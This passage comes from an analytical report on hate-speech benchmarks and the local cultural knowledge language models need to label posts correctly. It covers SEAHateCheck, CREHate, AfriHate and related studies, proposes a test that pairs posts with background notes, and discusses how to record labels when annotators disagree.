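*SEAHateCheck* is inconsistent about which language was hardest. The abstract names Tagalog, while the introduction mentions lower accuracy in Vietnamese and attributes it to the language's tones. The scores support the abstract, since Tagalog had the lowest average and was the weakest of the four languages for eight of the 12 models. Vietnamese had the highest average.

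Lack of training data probably explains much of the difficulty with Tagalog. Tagalog was not among Pangea's training languages, for example. When the team trained the nine open models on labelled social media posts, eight improved in Tagalog, by 3 to 16 points.

Thai was the hardest language for the four strongest models. The prompt may partly explain o3-mini's difficulty. The Thai prompt listed religion, ethnicity, gender and sexual identity, disability and age as protected characteristics, but omitted vulnerable workers, although the suite counts abuse of them as hate. A model that followed the prompt literally would get those cases wrong. This fits o3-mini's accuracy on openly hateful statements, which was about 91% in Thai but at least 96% in Tagalog and Vietnamese. On most of the harmless cases, o3-mini did better in Thai than in Tagalog.

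If this explanation is right, part of the low Thai score comes from the prompt and the labels following different standards, rather than from a gap in o3-mini's knowledge of Thai or Thailand. Breaking down its errors by target group would settle the question.

For o3-mini, F1 was lower on the generated cases than on the translated ones in all four languages, by 7 to 8 points in Indonesian and Tagalog and by about 3 in Thai and Vietnamese. But Indonesian and Tagalog were also the languages in which annotators most often rejected the intended label, so wrong labels could account for much of the drop.

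### The hardest tests

The abstract also states that "slang-based functional tests" were the hardest, because models struggled with culturally nuanced expressions. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeat the point about slang in their review of recent research. But none of the 22 tests is specifically about slang, and the detailed results show that most models did worst on counter-speech. The table gives o3-mini's accuracy on four of the tests.

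| Test | Expected label | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly dehumanising statements | hate | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | hate | 75% | 82% | 33% |
| Condemning hate by quoting it | non-hate | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Condemning hate by referring to it | non-hate | 29% | 57% | 45% |

In a typical counter-speech case, the writer says that calling a group "scum" is deeply hurtful. To label it correctly, a model has to detect that the writer is quoting someone else to object. That requires no knowledge of the Philippines or Vietnam, and Perspective had the same weakness in English, labeling 16% of the quoted cases correctly in 2020. The models therefore scored low because they confused quoting hate with expressing it, not because they lacked local knowledge.

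The slur test comes closest to a test of local words, but it makes up only 176 of the 16,415 cases that annotators checked, or about 1%. They checked 28 slur cases each in Tagalog and Vietnamese, and most of these seem to have failed the check. The accuracies reported for the 12 models are all multiples of one twelfth in Tagalog and of one ninth in Vietnamese, which suggests that only 12 Tagalog cases and nine Vietnamese cases remained. If so, o3-mini, which scored 33% in Vietnamese, got three of the nine cases right.

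The unanimity requirement therefore also removed more than half of the slur cases in those two languages, compared with 17% of all cases. This may be partly because people disagreed over how offensive the words were, as they did for some of the Thai slurs.

### Why the suites leave out posts that need local knowledge

A functional test is useful because a wrong answer points to a specific fault in the classifier, which is a strong reason to include only clear cases. If reasonable people disagree about the label, a "wrong" answer may just reflect a different opinion, and a developer who tries to correct it could make the classifier worse. HateCheck leaves out humour for this reason, after one interviewee called it "a value judgment thing". If a case depends on a missing thread, the fault lies with the test. Certainty about the labels matters even more when developers can't read the suite's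 language, because they have to trust the labels.

The same policy excludes most of the posts that this report is about. SEAHateCheck also has a rule against cases that need more context, but annotators applied that flag in only about 1% of their ratings and seldom agreed on which cases needed it (alpha was between −0.01 and 0.08). Even if every flag had fallen on a different case, the rule would explain only about 400 of the 2,836 cases that the team removed.

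The templates had already excluded such posts. If a sentence has to work equally well for Muslims, ethnic Chinese people and disabled people, its meaning can't depend on the history of any one of them. The rainbow comment couldn't become a template because it is about one country and one phrase. The Knin cartoon wouldn't work with another group in place of the Serbs, since the tractor would lose its meaning. SEAHateCheck acknowledges that templates are hard to tailor to particular targets, and that one or two sentences don't reflect how people talk online. The cases that SEA-LION wrote don't solve the problem, because the model was imitating cases that had passed the same check.

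Localisation therefore changes the names, slurs and wording in a test, but leaves its idea much the same. A high score shows that a model can recognise open hatred of ethnic Chinese people in Indonesian. This is useful to know, especially in languages with few datasets, but the score doesn't show whether the model would recognise an allusion to the anti-Chinese riots of May 1998.

However, a post such as the Knin cartoon can have a clear label because its meaning is obvious to local readers, even if other readers can't understand it. A suite could include posts like this and still meet the builders' requirement that each case have an unambiguous answer.

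### A proposed test of background knowledge

What follows is a proposal, not a description of an existing benchmark. For each post, the builders would write a short, neutral note stating the local fact that a reader needs. A model would then complete four tasks, each in a separate conversation so that no answer influenced another:

- label the post alone;
- label the same post with the note;
- label a matched post, for which the fact is irrelevant, with and without the note;
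- answer a direct question about the fact.

For the rainbow comment, the note would give the origin of the phrase "rainbow nation". The matched post could be "Wow. Sky turned completely black", from a discussion of the weather. The direct question would be "What does 'rainbow nation' mean?"

The matched post is necessary because any note about apartheid may make a model more inclined to see racism. The effect of the fact itself is therefore

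effect = change on the original posts − change on the matched posts

Suppose the notes raise the share of posts that a model labels as hate from 40% to 70% for the originals and from 10% to 20% for the matched posts. The effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points.

The direct question helps to explain wrong answers.

| Label without the note | Label with the note | Answer about the fact | Likely explanation |
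| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | right | wrong | the model lacked the fact |
| wrong | right | right | the model had the fact but didn't apply it |
| wrong | wrong | right or wrong | the model applied another standard, or couldn't connect the fact to the post |
| right | right | right | the model probably used what it knew |
| right | right | wrong | the model guessed, or relied on another clue |

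A single post could fit any of these patterns by chance, so the builders would need many posts and several runs of each task. They would also need posts that seem less hateful once the missing fact is known, such as a British post that uses "fag" to mean a cigarette. Without such posts, a model that answered "hate" whenever it received a note would appear to understand the notes.

To keep the labels certain, the builders could accept a post only if local annotators who had read the thread and detailed guidelines agreed on it unanimously. Outside annotators would then label it with and without the note. If they did equally well both times, the post wouldn't depend on local knowledge and wouldn't be useful for this test. The rainbow comment might not qualify, because CREHate records only a majority in South Africa, and an informed reader could still defend labelling it non-hate. New posts would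 also be safer because the comment is in a public dataset, so a model may have been trained on it and its labels.

Such a suite would take much more work per case than one built from templates, because a single template yields dozens of cases, while each of these posts needs its own fact, note and match. But even a few hundred posts from one country would test whether a model can interpret posts that depend on local knowledge, which SEAHateCheck's 13,579 cases don't.

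SEAHateCheck does not pair posts with local facts. Becker and colleagues' 2026 review does not describe any of the recent benchmarks it covers as doing so either. Those benchmarks cover hostile arguments that stay within platform rules, moderation in 17 languages, and hateful memes, among other things. The review is brief, however, so such a benchmark may exist outside it.

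## Whether language models have local knowledge and use it

A language model can mislabel the rainbow comment because it never learned the phrase "rainbow nation", because it learned the phrase but doesn't recall it while labelling, or because it applies a different standard from most South African annotators.

Each problem needs a different remedy. If the model lacks the fact, someone has to supply it. If the model fails to recall the fact, asking it to look for allusions may be enough. If the model applies a different standard, more facts won't help, but guidelines or labelled examples might.

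Most published experiments only compare a model's labels with people's, so a wrong label could have any of these causes. But the posts and prompts give some indication of which ability an experiment mainly tests.

### GPT-4 and the five countries

Lee and colleagues tested five models, none newer than November 2023, on CREHate, so the results are dated. They asked each model whether a post was hate or non-hate, without naming a country. They averaged the results over ten versions of the prompt (five wordings, each with the two answer options in both orders). GPT-4 was the most accurate.

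| Posts | American labels | British labels | Australian labels | South African labels | Singaporean labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,580 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| 980 from SBIC | 82.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| 600 local comments | 78.2% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the GPT models favour the labels of the United States, Britain and Australia. This describes GPT-4 fairly well, but the other models less so. GPT-3.5 matched Singapore's labels slightly more often than America's (71.9% against 70.6%). On the local comments, Google's Flan-T5 matched Singapore's labels best and America's worst.

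On average, any two countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts and GPT-4 agreed with the five countries on 78.2%, so it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. Singapore's labels were also unusual among the human ones, matching South Africa's on 74.0% of posts and Britain's on about 77%. GPT-4 matched Singapore's labels on 74.7%, which is at the low end of that range, but people in other countries shared most of its difficulty with Singapore.

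No model could get close to 100% on this test, because each country label depends on only five votes. Random groups of five agreed on 81% of the posts. If a group's label matches the view of a much larger pool of annotators with probability q, two groups agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81, which gives q ≈ 0.89

Even a model that always predicted the larger pool's view would therefore match a group of five only about 89% of the time, or less if some posts are much more divisive than others.

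The team tested whether split votes explained GPT-4's lower score for Singapore by looking only at posts on which all five annotators from a country had agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so split votes are not the main explanation. But the prompt hadn't told GPT-4 whose standard to use, so we can't tell from this result whether it misunderstood some posts or understood them and judged them more as Americans would.

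The local comments come closer to testing knowledge. GPT-4 scored an average of 3.7 percentage points lower on them than on the SBIC posts. However, the local comments were also harder to label. Agreement between the human country labels fell by 4.3 points, and the team had deliberately chosen many comments that local annotators disagreed about.

The drop was largest for the South African labels, at 6.8 points. We would expect this if GPT-4 missed South African references, and the South African comments were also the ones Australian and British annotators most often said they couldn't judge. But the main results combine all four sets of local comments, so the extra errors could have been on comments from elsewhere.

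### Naming a country in the prompt

Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-4 whether each post was hate speech in a particular country. This question mainly tests whether the model can apply a country's standard, although the words "in South Africa" might also help it recall a South African phrase.

Accuracy did not improve. Against the named country's own labels, it stayed the same for Britain and fell slightly for the other four countries, most of all for Singapore (by 1.4 points). GPT-4 did react to the country's name, since 6.5% to 8% of its labels changed. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one. If a share c of the labels changes and accuracy changes by Δ, then

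share corrected = (c + Δ) / 2

For Singapore, this means that GPT-4 changed roughly 3% of the labels from wrong to right and roughly 4% from right to wrong, so it would have been slightly more accurate if it had ignored the country.

Bui and colleagues found much the same when they tested five models from 2024 that can read images on the memes in Multi3Hate. On the English memes, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian. American annotators agreed with Indian annotators on 67% of the memes, so GPT-4o matched the Indian labels less often than the Americans did.

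The team tried 50 combinations of model, meme language and prompt (with or without the caption typed out). The models matched Indian labels worst in 30 of them and American labels best in 42. In one of the other eight, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched German labels slightly better than American ones when the memes were in German.

These results mostly reflect standards for what counts as hateful, because the memes came from an English-language website and the team hadn't chosen them for their local references. The Cologne meme, however, requires local knowledge, and a model that doesn't connect New Year in Cologne with the assaults of 2015 could match a German's label only by luck.

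Bui and colleagues tried two ways to bring the models' labels closer to those of each country. One was to write the prompt in the country's main language, which made no significant difference to the match. With a Hindi prompt and Hindi memes, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL matched Indian labels 5.1 points more often, but its match with German, Mexican and Chinese labels improved by at least as much. If the improvement was real, the model had probably become better at the task in general, rather than at judging as an Indian would.

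The other method was to name the country. The table shows how this changed accuracy, in percentage points, for memes in that country's language.

| Country named | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Germany | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Mexico | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| India | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| China | −1.4 | −2.7 |

None of these changes is statistically significant alone, but nine of the ten are negative. A country's name specifies whose standard to use but not what that standard is. The model may then rely on the country's reputation and become stricter or more lenient about all posts, instead of changing its judgments only on the few that people there see differently. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

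### Predicting individual annotators

In the newer *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) used CREHate to have models predict each annotator's label rather than a country's majority label. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to compare different kinds of information about the annotator: nationality, age, education, ethnicity, gender, politics, religion, sexual orientation, and five other posts with the labels that person had given them.

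| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post only | 57.2% | 0.55 |
| Post and annotator's background | 56.8% | 0.48 |
| Post and five past labels | 61.5% | 0.58 |
| Post, background and past labels | 60.3% | 0.57 |

Giving the model an annotator's past labels helped, while describing the annotator's background did not. This makes sense if individuals differ more than groups do, because five labels are direct evidence of how strict an annotator is. But labelled posts also show a weak model what the task looks like. Giving the model five labels from a different annotator would show how much of the gain came from seeing examples of the task.

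OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better, with 71.1% accuracy when the prompt described the annotator. This is lower than GPT-4's 78.2% against country labels, but GPT-5 isn't necessarily worse, because one person's answer is harder to predict than the majority answer of five people. The paper tested GPT-5 only with the annotator's background in the prompt, so it can't show whether that information helped.

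GPT-5 predicted an annotator's label about as well as the label of a randomly chosen annotator from the same country would have. Average alpha within the five countries was about 0.40. Slightly under half of CREHate's labels are hate, so two labels drawn at random would differ about half the time. Two annotators from the same country therefore disagreed on about (1 − 0.40) × 0.50 = 30% of the posts and agreed on about 70%.

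Small models that the researchers trained on thousands of CREHate's labels did better still. BERT, a model from 2018, reached 76.4% accuracy, and the paper's own system reached 77.4%. When the researchers removed all information about the annotator from their system, its accuracy fell by only about one point, to 76.2%.

Nationality may not reveal much about what a person considers hateful. In CREHate, Singaporeans agreed with each other less often than they did with Americans. The researchers also doubt that their system had learned anything about culture. They gave it two versions of a sentence, one calling women disgusting and the other calling men disgusting, and expected it to predict that each sex would be more sensitive to insults against itself. It predicted that women would be slightly more likely than men to find each version hateful.

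GPT-5's result doesn't show whether newer models have more local knowledge than GPT-4 had. It is an average over all kinds of posts, most of which don't require local knowledge, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. Running Lee and colleagues' original prompts on a current model would give a direct comparison with the 2023 results. A better comparison would report results for the South African comments separately and check the model's answers against South African labels.

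### Language skill and local knowledge in AfriHate

Local knowledge is even harder to isolate in AfriHate, because its tweets are in 15 languages and a model may not be able to read a given tweet. Muhammad and colleagues compared language models with smaller classifiers they trained on the labelled tweets. The best classifier, AfroXLMR-76L, had already learned from text in all 15 languages.

| System | Average F1 |
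| --- | --- |
| AfroXLMR-76L, trained on all 15 languages together | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o with 20 labelled examples in the prompt | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o zero-shot | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B with 20 labelled examples | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B zero-shot | 37.0 |

(The paper's text gives GPT-4o slightly lower averages, 70.8 and 61.9.) The paper calls these scores macro F1, which would give hate, abusive and neutral equal weight. But its breakdown by label shows much lower macro scores for some languages, such as 63.7 instead of 78.7 for the trained classifier in Twi. The higher figures probably give common labels more weight. Averaging the macro scores in the breakdown gives 74.3 for the trained classifier and 68.0 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. The gap is about six points with either set of scores.

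Part of that gap must come from language skill. Zero-shot, GPT-4o scored 75.2 in Yoruba but only 45.8 in Tigrinya, which is written in the Ethiopic script and has little text online. The effect is clearer in smaller models. AfriBERTa, which was not trained on Arabic script, scored 30 on one Arabic dialect, compared with 61 for a similar model trained on the script. A model without that training would misread even the plainest insult, so its score would not measure its knowledge of North Africa.

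Nigerian Pidgin is a better test for missing knowledge because much of its vocabulary comes from English. GPT-4o scored 65.9 zero-shot and 65.4 with 20 examples. The trained classifier scored only 69.2, although it was trained on about 7,400 Pidgin tweets, more than for any other language except Swahili. Something other than difficulty reading Pidgin must have limited both models. It could be a lack of knowledge about Nigerian politics and ethnic names, which a tweet like the one about Biafra requires, or equally the difficulty of separating hate from abuse.

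Labelled examples helped GPT-4o most in Twi, where its score rose by 23 points. Twenty tweets can't teach a model much about Ghana, but a model can learn from them that most of the Twi tweets are labelled abusive. Learning this would raise its score even if it understood no more of the local references.

The prompts and AfriHate defined hate speech differently, too. The prompts used definitions from the United Nations and a dictionary, whereas AfriHate also counts hatred of people for their politics. A model that followed the prompt closely might label an attack on a party's supporters as merely abusive. This would lower its score most in Tigrinya, where politics was the most common target. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful Tigrinya tweets was 64, compared with 85 for the trained classifier, which had learned AfriHate's standard from the labels. GPT-4o's gap could also be due to a poor understanding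 of Tigrinya.

In Yoruba, by contrast, GPT-4o identified hateful tweets better than the trained classifier did, with an F1 of 53 compared with 12. AfriHate has only 150 hateful Yoruba tweets, and at least 100 are in the test set, so the classifier had very few to learn from. GPT-4o must have relied on something it had learned elsewhere, whether about Nigeria or about hate in general.

A researcher could separate language skill from local knowledge by having native speakers translate the tweets into plain English but leave names, nicknames and allusions unchanged. If a model still mislabeled a tweet, language would no longer be the reason. Adding a short note explaining the allusion would then show whether the model had failed because it lacked that fact.

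### Background written by a model

In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) gave a small classifier a short background text for each tweet it labelled. The tweets came from ImplicitHateCorpus, which contains 21,480 tweets from the accounts of American hate groups. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the background texts. Its prompt asked for objective information about people, events and implicit meanings, and did not mention hate speech.

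They tried four ways of combining the tweet with the background, and compared them with two older sources of information. One was Wikipedia, from which software took summaries of the people and things named in a tweet. The other was ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and their relationships. They also had Gemini label the tweets directly.

| Method | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 0.72 |
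| Tweet with Wikipedia summaries | 0.70 |
| Tweet with ConceptNet | 0.74 |
| Gemini's background, processed separately from the tweet | 0.75 |
| Gemini's background, added to the end of the tweet | 0.73 |
| Gemini's background, merged with the tweet inside the classifier | 0.71 |
| Tweet rewritten by Gemini to include the background | 0.71 |
| Gemini labels the tweet directly | 0.70 |

The best method scored three points higher than using the tweet alone but only one point higher than ConceptNet, and two of the four methods did worse than using no background. The classifier seems to have needed the tweet and the background to be kept separate. The background was more than four times as long as the average tweet, so it could easily outweigh the original words.

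The gain may not have come from facts. Gemini also generated explanations of implicit meanings, and these may describe a tweet as mocking a particular group, which is close to labeling it. A version limited to facts would show how much the facts contributed. Attaching each background text to the wrong tweet would be another useful control.

The experiment also can't show that Gemini fails to use information it already has when it labels a post. Gemini's direct labels were worse than the classifier's, but the classifier had trained on thousands of labels from this dataset and Gemini had been given none. To test for that failure, Brook and Markov would have needed to compare Gemini's labels before and after it wrote the background. An improvement would mean that the model already held useful information but hadn't applied it.

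On a second dataset of misogynous memes, generated background raised macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. Labeling directly with Gemini was the simplest method and scored highest, at 0.86.

All the tweets were American, and a model trained largely on English text from the internet has presumably learned a great deal about American politics. It may have learned much less about a Singaporean nickname. Having the model write the background can help it recall what it has learned, but can't supply a fact that it never learned.

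### Background that makes the label worse

A model that lacks a fact may give a false one instead. One of the misogynous memes shows Bill Cosby, the American comedian whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them, with a caption about someone who will stop laughing after a drink. Gemini identified the man as the father in a different sitcom and described the meme as a humorous warning about overindulgence. The classifier missed the misogyny when given this background, although it had labelled the meme correctly without it.

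Accurate, relevant background can also mislead a classifier. One tweet criticised an American far-right movement by warning that becoming a "groyper", as its followers are called, ruins your life. Once the classifier had a long description of groypers and their beliefs, it failed to detect that the writer opposed the movement and labelled the tweet hateful.

Adding background information can also make a classifier miss hate that it previously recognised. One tweet called for the killing of all Christians, and the classifier recognised it as hate until Brook and Markov added an explanation. The neutral, encyclopaedic text probably made the whole input look more like a description than a threat.

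Such errors affected about 8% of the test tweets. The background led the classifier to flag 187 harmless tweets that it had previously labelled correctly, and to miss 158 hateful ones. The overall score still rose, so the background must have corrected many other labels. Dataset builders who use generated notes should therefore check the notes as well as the final score, particularly for countries where the model's local knowledge is weaker.

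### Background from minority communities

People can write the background instead. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of two minorities in Bangladesh: Hindus, and the Chakma, an Indigenous people living mainly in the south-eastern hills. Over a month, the participants shared posts they found insensitive and explained why, citing scripture, documents on Indigenous rights and their own experience. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

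Das and colleagues then connected these texts to GPT-4 using retrieval-augmented generation. When somebody submits a post, software searches the collection for passages with a similar meaning and adds the two closest to the prompt, from which GPT-4 writes its feedback in Bengali. The passages can supply facts that the model never learned, and the model doesn't have to recall the facts it did learn.

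In one test post, a Bengali writer told people who want the army to leave "the hills" that they don't know much. The hills are the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where the Chakma and other Indigenous peoples have faced displacement, settlement on their land and a heavy military presence. GPT-4 identified nothing hateful, hurtful or insensitive in the post on its own, but when given the retrieved passages, it described the post as dismissive of those asking for the army's withdrawal. An expert on Indigenous rights found the second answer more accurate.

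In this example, the participants' explanations combined facts about the army's history in the hills with the judgement that it is insensitive to call the army's critics ignorant. GPT-4 may have changed its answer because it learned about the hills, or because it learned from the passages that people there object to such remarks. In either case, the post is probably not hate speech under CREHate's definition, since the writer insults people for their opinion.

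The evidence that retrieval improves answers is thin. Das and colleagues showed that it changed GPT-4's wording significantly, but that doesn't mean the answers improved. Two experts, one from each minority, reviewed the answers to ten posts. They often preferred the answers with retrieval, but found that answers sometimes missed a problem with or without it. One answer explained why Indigenous people object to a common Bengali term for them but didn't mention a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women.

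The test posts also came from the same collection that the software searched, so it could retrieve the community's explanation of the post that GPT-4 was assessing. A fairer test would use new posts, including harmless ones about Hindus and the Chakma. Without harmless posts, nobody can tell whether retrieval makes the model better at recognising insensitive speech or just more likely to label any post insensitive.

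Das and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to moderate in five different roles: teacher, mediator, judge, representative of Bangladeshi society and protector of minorities. Fifteen people chose the answers they found most useful, and their preferences differed significantly between Bengalis and Indigenous participants (p = 0.01) but not between Muslims and Hindus (p = 0.60). The sample is too small to show that religion is irrelevant. Because participants judged usefulness rather than accuracy, the study gives no reason to expect that giving a model a role improves its labels.

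### Deciding which posts need background

If background sometimes makes labels worse, it would help to add it only where a post needs it. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, built a system called FAID that sorts posts into three categories before labelling them:

- "Shallow" posts have a meaning that is visible on the surface.
- "Targeted" posts point to a person, place, time or event that the reader has to identify. In the paper's example, a joke that the Atlantic is a big cup of bubble tea alludes to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships.
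- "Context-dependent" posts are ambiguous without their surroundings, such as a remark that a woman is "brave" to wear something.

The targeted category roughly corresponds to missing background knowledge, and the context-dependent category to missing conversational context. FAID labels shallow posts with a small classifier. For targeted posts, a language model first writes an explanation, and a classifier then learns from the posts and explanations together. For context-dependent posts, a language model infers the missing context using rules it revised during training.

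The paper argues that looking up facts for a post that doesn't need them can add noise. The team also applied each method to the wrong categories to test the design. The table shows accuracy on posts from SBIC.

| Category | Small classifier | Generated explanation | Inferred context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 81.6% | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| Targeted | 66.6% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Context-dependent | 66.2% | 71.3% | 80.9% |

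The results for shallow posts support the argument. Using the method with explanations lowered accuracy by 6 points on this dataset and by 7 to 12 on the three others, one English and two Chinese. The specific concern in the paper was that facts would obscure the sarcasm in context-dependent posts, but on those posts the same method beat the small classifier in all four datasets, by 1 to 5 points. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the facts, because the method for targeted posts also retrains on its own guesses. The facts also came from a language model's memory rather than a search.

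Inferring a missing conversation is riskier than explaining an allusion, because the model cannot check its guess. FAID failed on a remark, labelled as hate in the dataset, that somebody would enjoy the "new camp facilities". The model inferred an innocent setting, as a person who hadn't seen the thread might easily have done.

Sorting posts by the information they need is also difficult because, as noted earlier, whether a post is complete depends on the reader. A model that misses the allusion in the bubble tea joke needs an explanation, but one that recognises it does not. FAID also relies on visible clues to sort posts, and its definition of targeted posts mentions clues to a time, place, person or event. The rainbow comment has none, so a system like this could easily treat it as shallow and never look for the fact needed to interpret it.

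It might be safer to ask the model to list possible allusions in every post and then look up only those. This would take longer than sorting, since FAID needs only about 0.04 seconds for a shallow post but several seconds when it calls a language model. The extra time would hardly matter for a dataset of a few thousand posts.

### Over-flagging of local words

A model can know the dictionary definition of a slur and still fail to recognise that the writer is using it affectionately, so some posts look more hateful to the model than to the community that wrote them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested for this problem in four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems, using the 300 posts from the earlier study of reclaimed slurs. The audit tested knowledge of a community's usage rather than a country's, but Nigerian or Singaporean slang could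 cause the same problem.

Each system had to decide whether the slur in a post was reclaimed or derogatory. Across all three slurs, kappa with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was close to zero or negative for nearly every system. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have matched the majority on about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to their prompts. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

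These figures probably overstate how badly the models did. The annotators agreed very little about which uses were reclaimed, so no system could match their majority reliably. They also answered as if the writer belonged to the group. Unless the prompts stated this too, a model that allowed for an outside writer had a harder task. WildGuard's developers also designed it to check conversations between people and chatbots, not social media posts.

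The researchers then gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses. F1 for reclaimed uses rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four of the systems, including GPT-4o, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, it rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the definitions lowered ShieldGemma's hate scores for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it would also miss more genuine insults.

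Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their labels. Without definitions, the models described the b-word in terms of affection and play, and the f-word in terms of identity and relationships. With definitions, they wrote about "pride", "camaraderie" and "identity", words taken from the definitions, whichever slur they were discussing. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions can't replace judgement about context. Dataset builders should also be careful about treating a model's explanation as evidence that it understood a post, since the model may only be repeating the prompt.

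Interpreting many local words requires a specific fact, which a general definition of reclamation does not supply. A note that "fag" means a cigarette in Britain would probably clarify many posts that a paragraph about in-group pride would not. The audit did not test such notes, and it used mostly small or older models, so current ones may respond differently.

### Events after a model's training

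A model's training data can't include events that happened after the data was collected. The Singaporean comment about the repeal of 377A is an example. Google released Flan-T5 in October 2022, a month before Singapore's parliament voted for the repeal, so its training data couldn't have included the vote. If someone had asked it for background on 377A and named Singapore in the prompt, it could still at best have described the ban as current law.

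Newer models know about 377A, but the same problem recurs with every new scandal, nickname and slogan. Brook and Markov warn that both of their datasets cover short periods and that online references change quickly, so their gains may not carry over to later posts. They didn't measure how much smaller the gains would be on newer posts.

Retrieval can help here if somebody keeps the collection up to date. Das and colleagues chose it over further training partly because community members can add explanations without retraining the model. But somebody still has to notice a new insult and write the explanation, and the first posts to use it will appear before then. Connecting the model to a news search would be faster, but it would work better for public events than for slang that journalists haven't noticed.

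Each note in such a collection should also have a date. A 2023 note that sex between men is legal in Singapore would help a model interpret a comment about the repeal, but would mislead it about a comment from 2019.

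## What label to record when a post cannot be settled

Some posts remain unsettled even after a dataset builder has recruited local annotators and restored the thread around the post. The builder still has to record something, and the same annotators' answers can produce opposite labels under different rules.

### One post and twenty annotators

Suppose a news site in an imaginary island country reports the opening of a housing estate, and somebody comments, "The ferry still runs on Sundays." A generation ago, the government expelled a minority from the island by ferry, on a Sunday. People who know this can take the comment as telling the minority to leave. Anyone else will probably see a remark about transport. Ten local annotators and ten from one other country give these answers:

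| Annotators | Hate | Non-hate | Cannot judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten local | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten outside | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| All twenty | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The builder has at least six options. The last column shows what a classifier would learn from many posts like this one.

| Rule | Recorded label | What a classifier learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled majority | non-hate | to leave such comments alone |
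| Local majority | hate | to flag them |
| One label per country | hate for the island, non-hate for the other country | to give different answers for different countries |
| Full distribution | 40% hate, 45% non-hate, 15% cannot judge | to be unsure |
| Abstention unless two thirds of all answers match | cannot judge | to pass such comments to a person |
| Removal | none | nothing |

The pooled majority is non-hate by a single vote, and it depends on whom the builder happened to recruit. Among the annotators who chose hate or non-hate, seven of the nine locals chose hate, but only one of the eight outsiders. If local annotators cast a share w of these votes, then

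share of votes for hate = 7/9 × w + 1/8 × (1 − w)

This is more than half only when w is above about 57%. Most builders of English datasets didn't record where their annotators lived, so nobody can tell whether their labels fall above or below such a threshold.

The local majority is a better guide to what the comment means, but it leaves out the two local annotators who chose non-hate. They may have been too young to know about the ferry, or they may have known and thought the comment too vague to count as an attack.

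Country labels preserve the difference between the two groups, but a classifier can learn from them only if its input includes the country. Otherwise it receives the same text with two contradictory labels. A platform that shows the comment in both countries still has to decide whether to leave it up.

With the full distribution, training usually minimises

loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + q₃ log p₃)

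where each q is the share of annotators who gave an answer and each p is the probability the classifier gives it. The loss is smallest when every p equals its q, so the classifier learns to put the probability of hate at 40%. This is more honest than a bare "non-hate". However, a post that everybody understands, and that divides both groups evenly, could produce almost the same figures. Keeping a separate distribution for each group would distinguish the two cases.

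Whether a post gets a label also depends on whose answers count. Among all twenty annotators, 45% chose the most common answer, so the two-thirds rule leaves the comment unlabelled. Among the local annotators, 70% did, and the same rule labels it hate. The builder should also separate two reasons for abstaining. An annotator who doesn't know what the ferry refers to needs to be told or replaced by someone who knows, whereas one who knows the history and still can't decide has given evidence that the post is borderline. Asking "Do you understand this post?" before "Is it hateful?" would separate these cases, at least for annotators who realise they are missing something.

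Removing the post makes the dataset cleaner but the classifier's score less informative. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts in a test set need local knowledge, and a classifier labels 40% of those correctly and 90% of the rest. Its accuracy is 85%. If the builder removes the 100 difficult posts, measured accuracy rises to 90% although the classifier hasn't changed. Builders of country-specific test suites had good reasons to exclude unclear cases, but a dataset meant to represent real posts has to keep them.

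Storing each annotator's answer and country is safest, because a builder can calculate any of the labels above from those but can't recover the answers from a label.

### How existing datasets handle doubt

CREHate let annotators abstain by answering "I don't know", but Lee and colleagues discouraged this and warned that repeated use could lead to rejection. The warning is understandable, because someone in a hurry could choose that answer for all 15 posts in a task. But the team already screened for careless work by including four attention checks in each task and discarding the work of anyone who failed one.

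A warning like this could easily change the label of the ferry comment. If the three annotators who couldn't judge it felt obliged to choose and picked the harmless reading, non-hate would win by 12 votes to eight instead of nine to eight, and the label would look more secure because three people had hidden their doubts.

"I don't know" answers didn't count towards a country's five votes, so if nine out of 14 people from a country said they couldn't judge a post, the other five would still decide that country's label.

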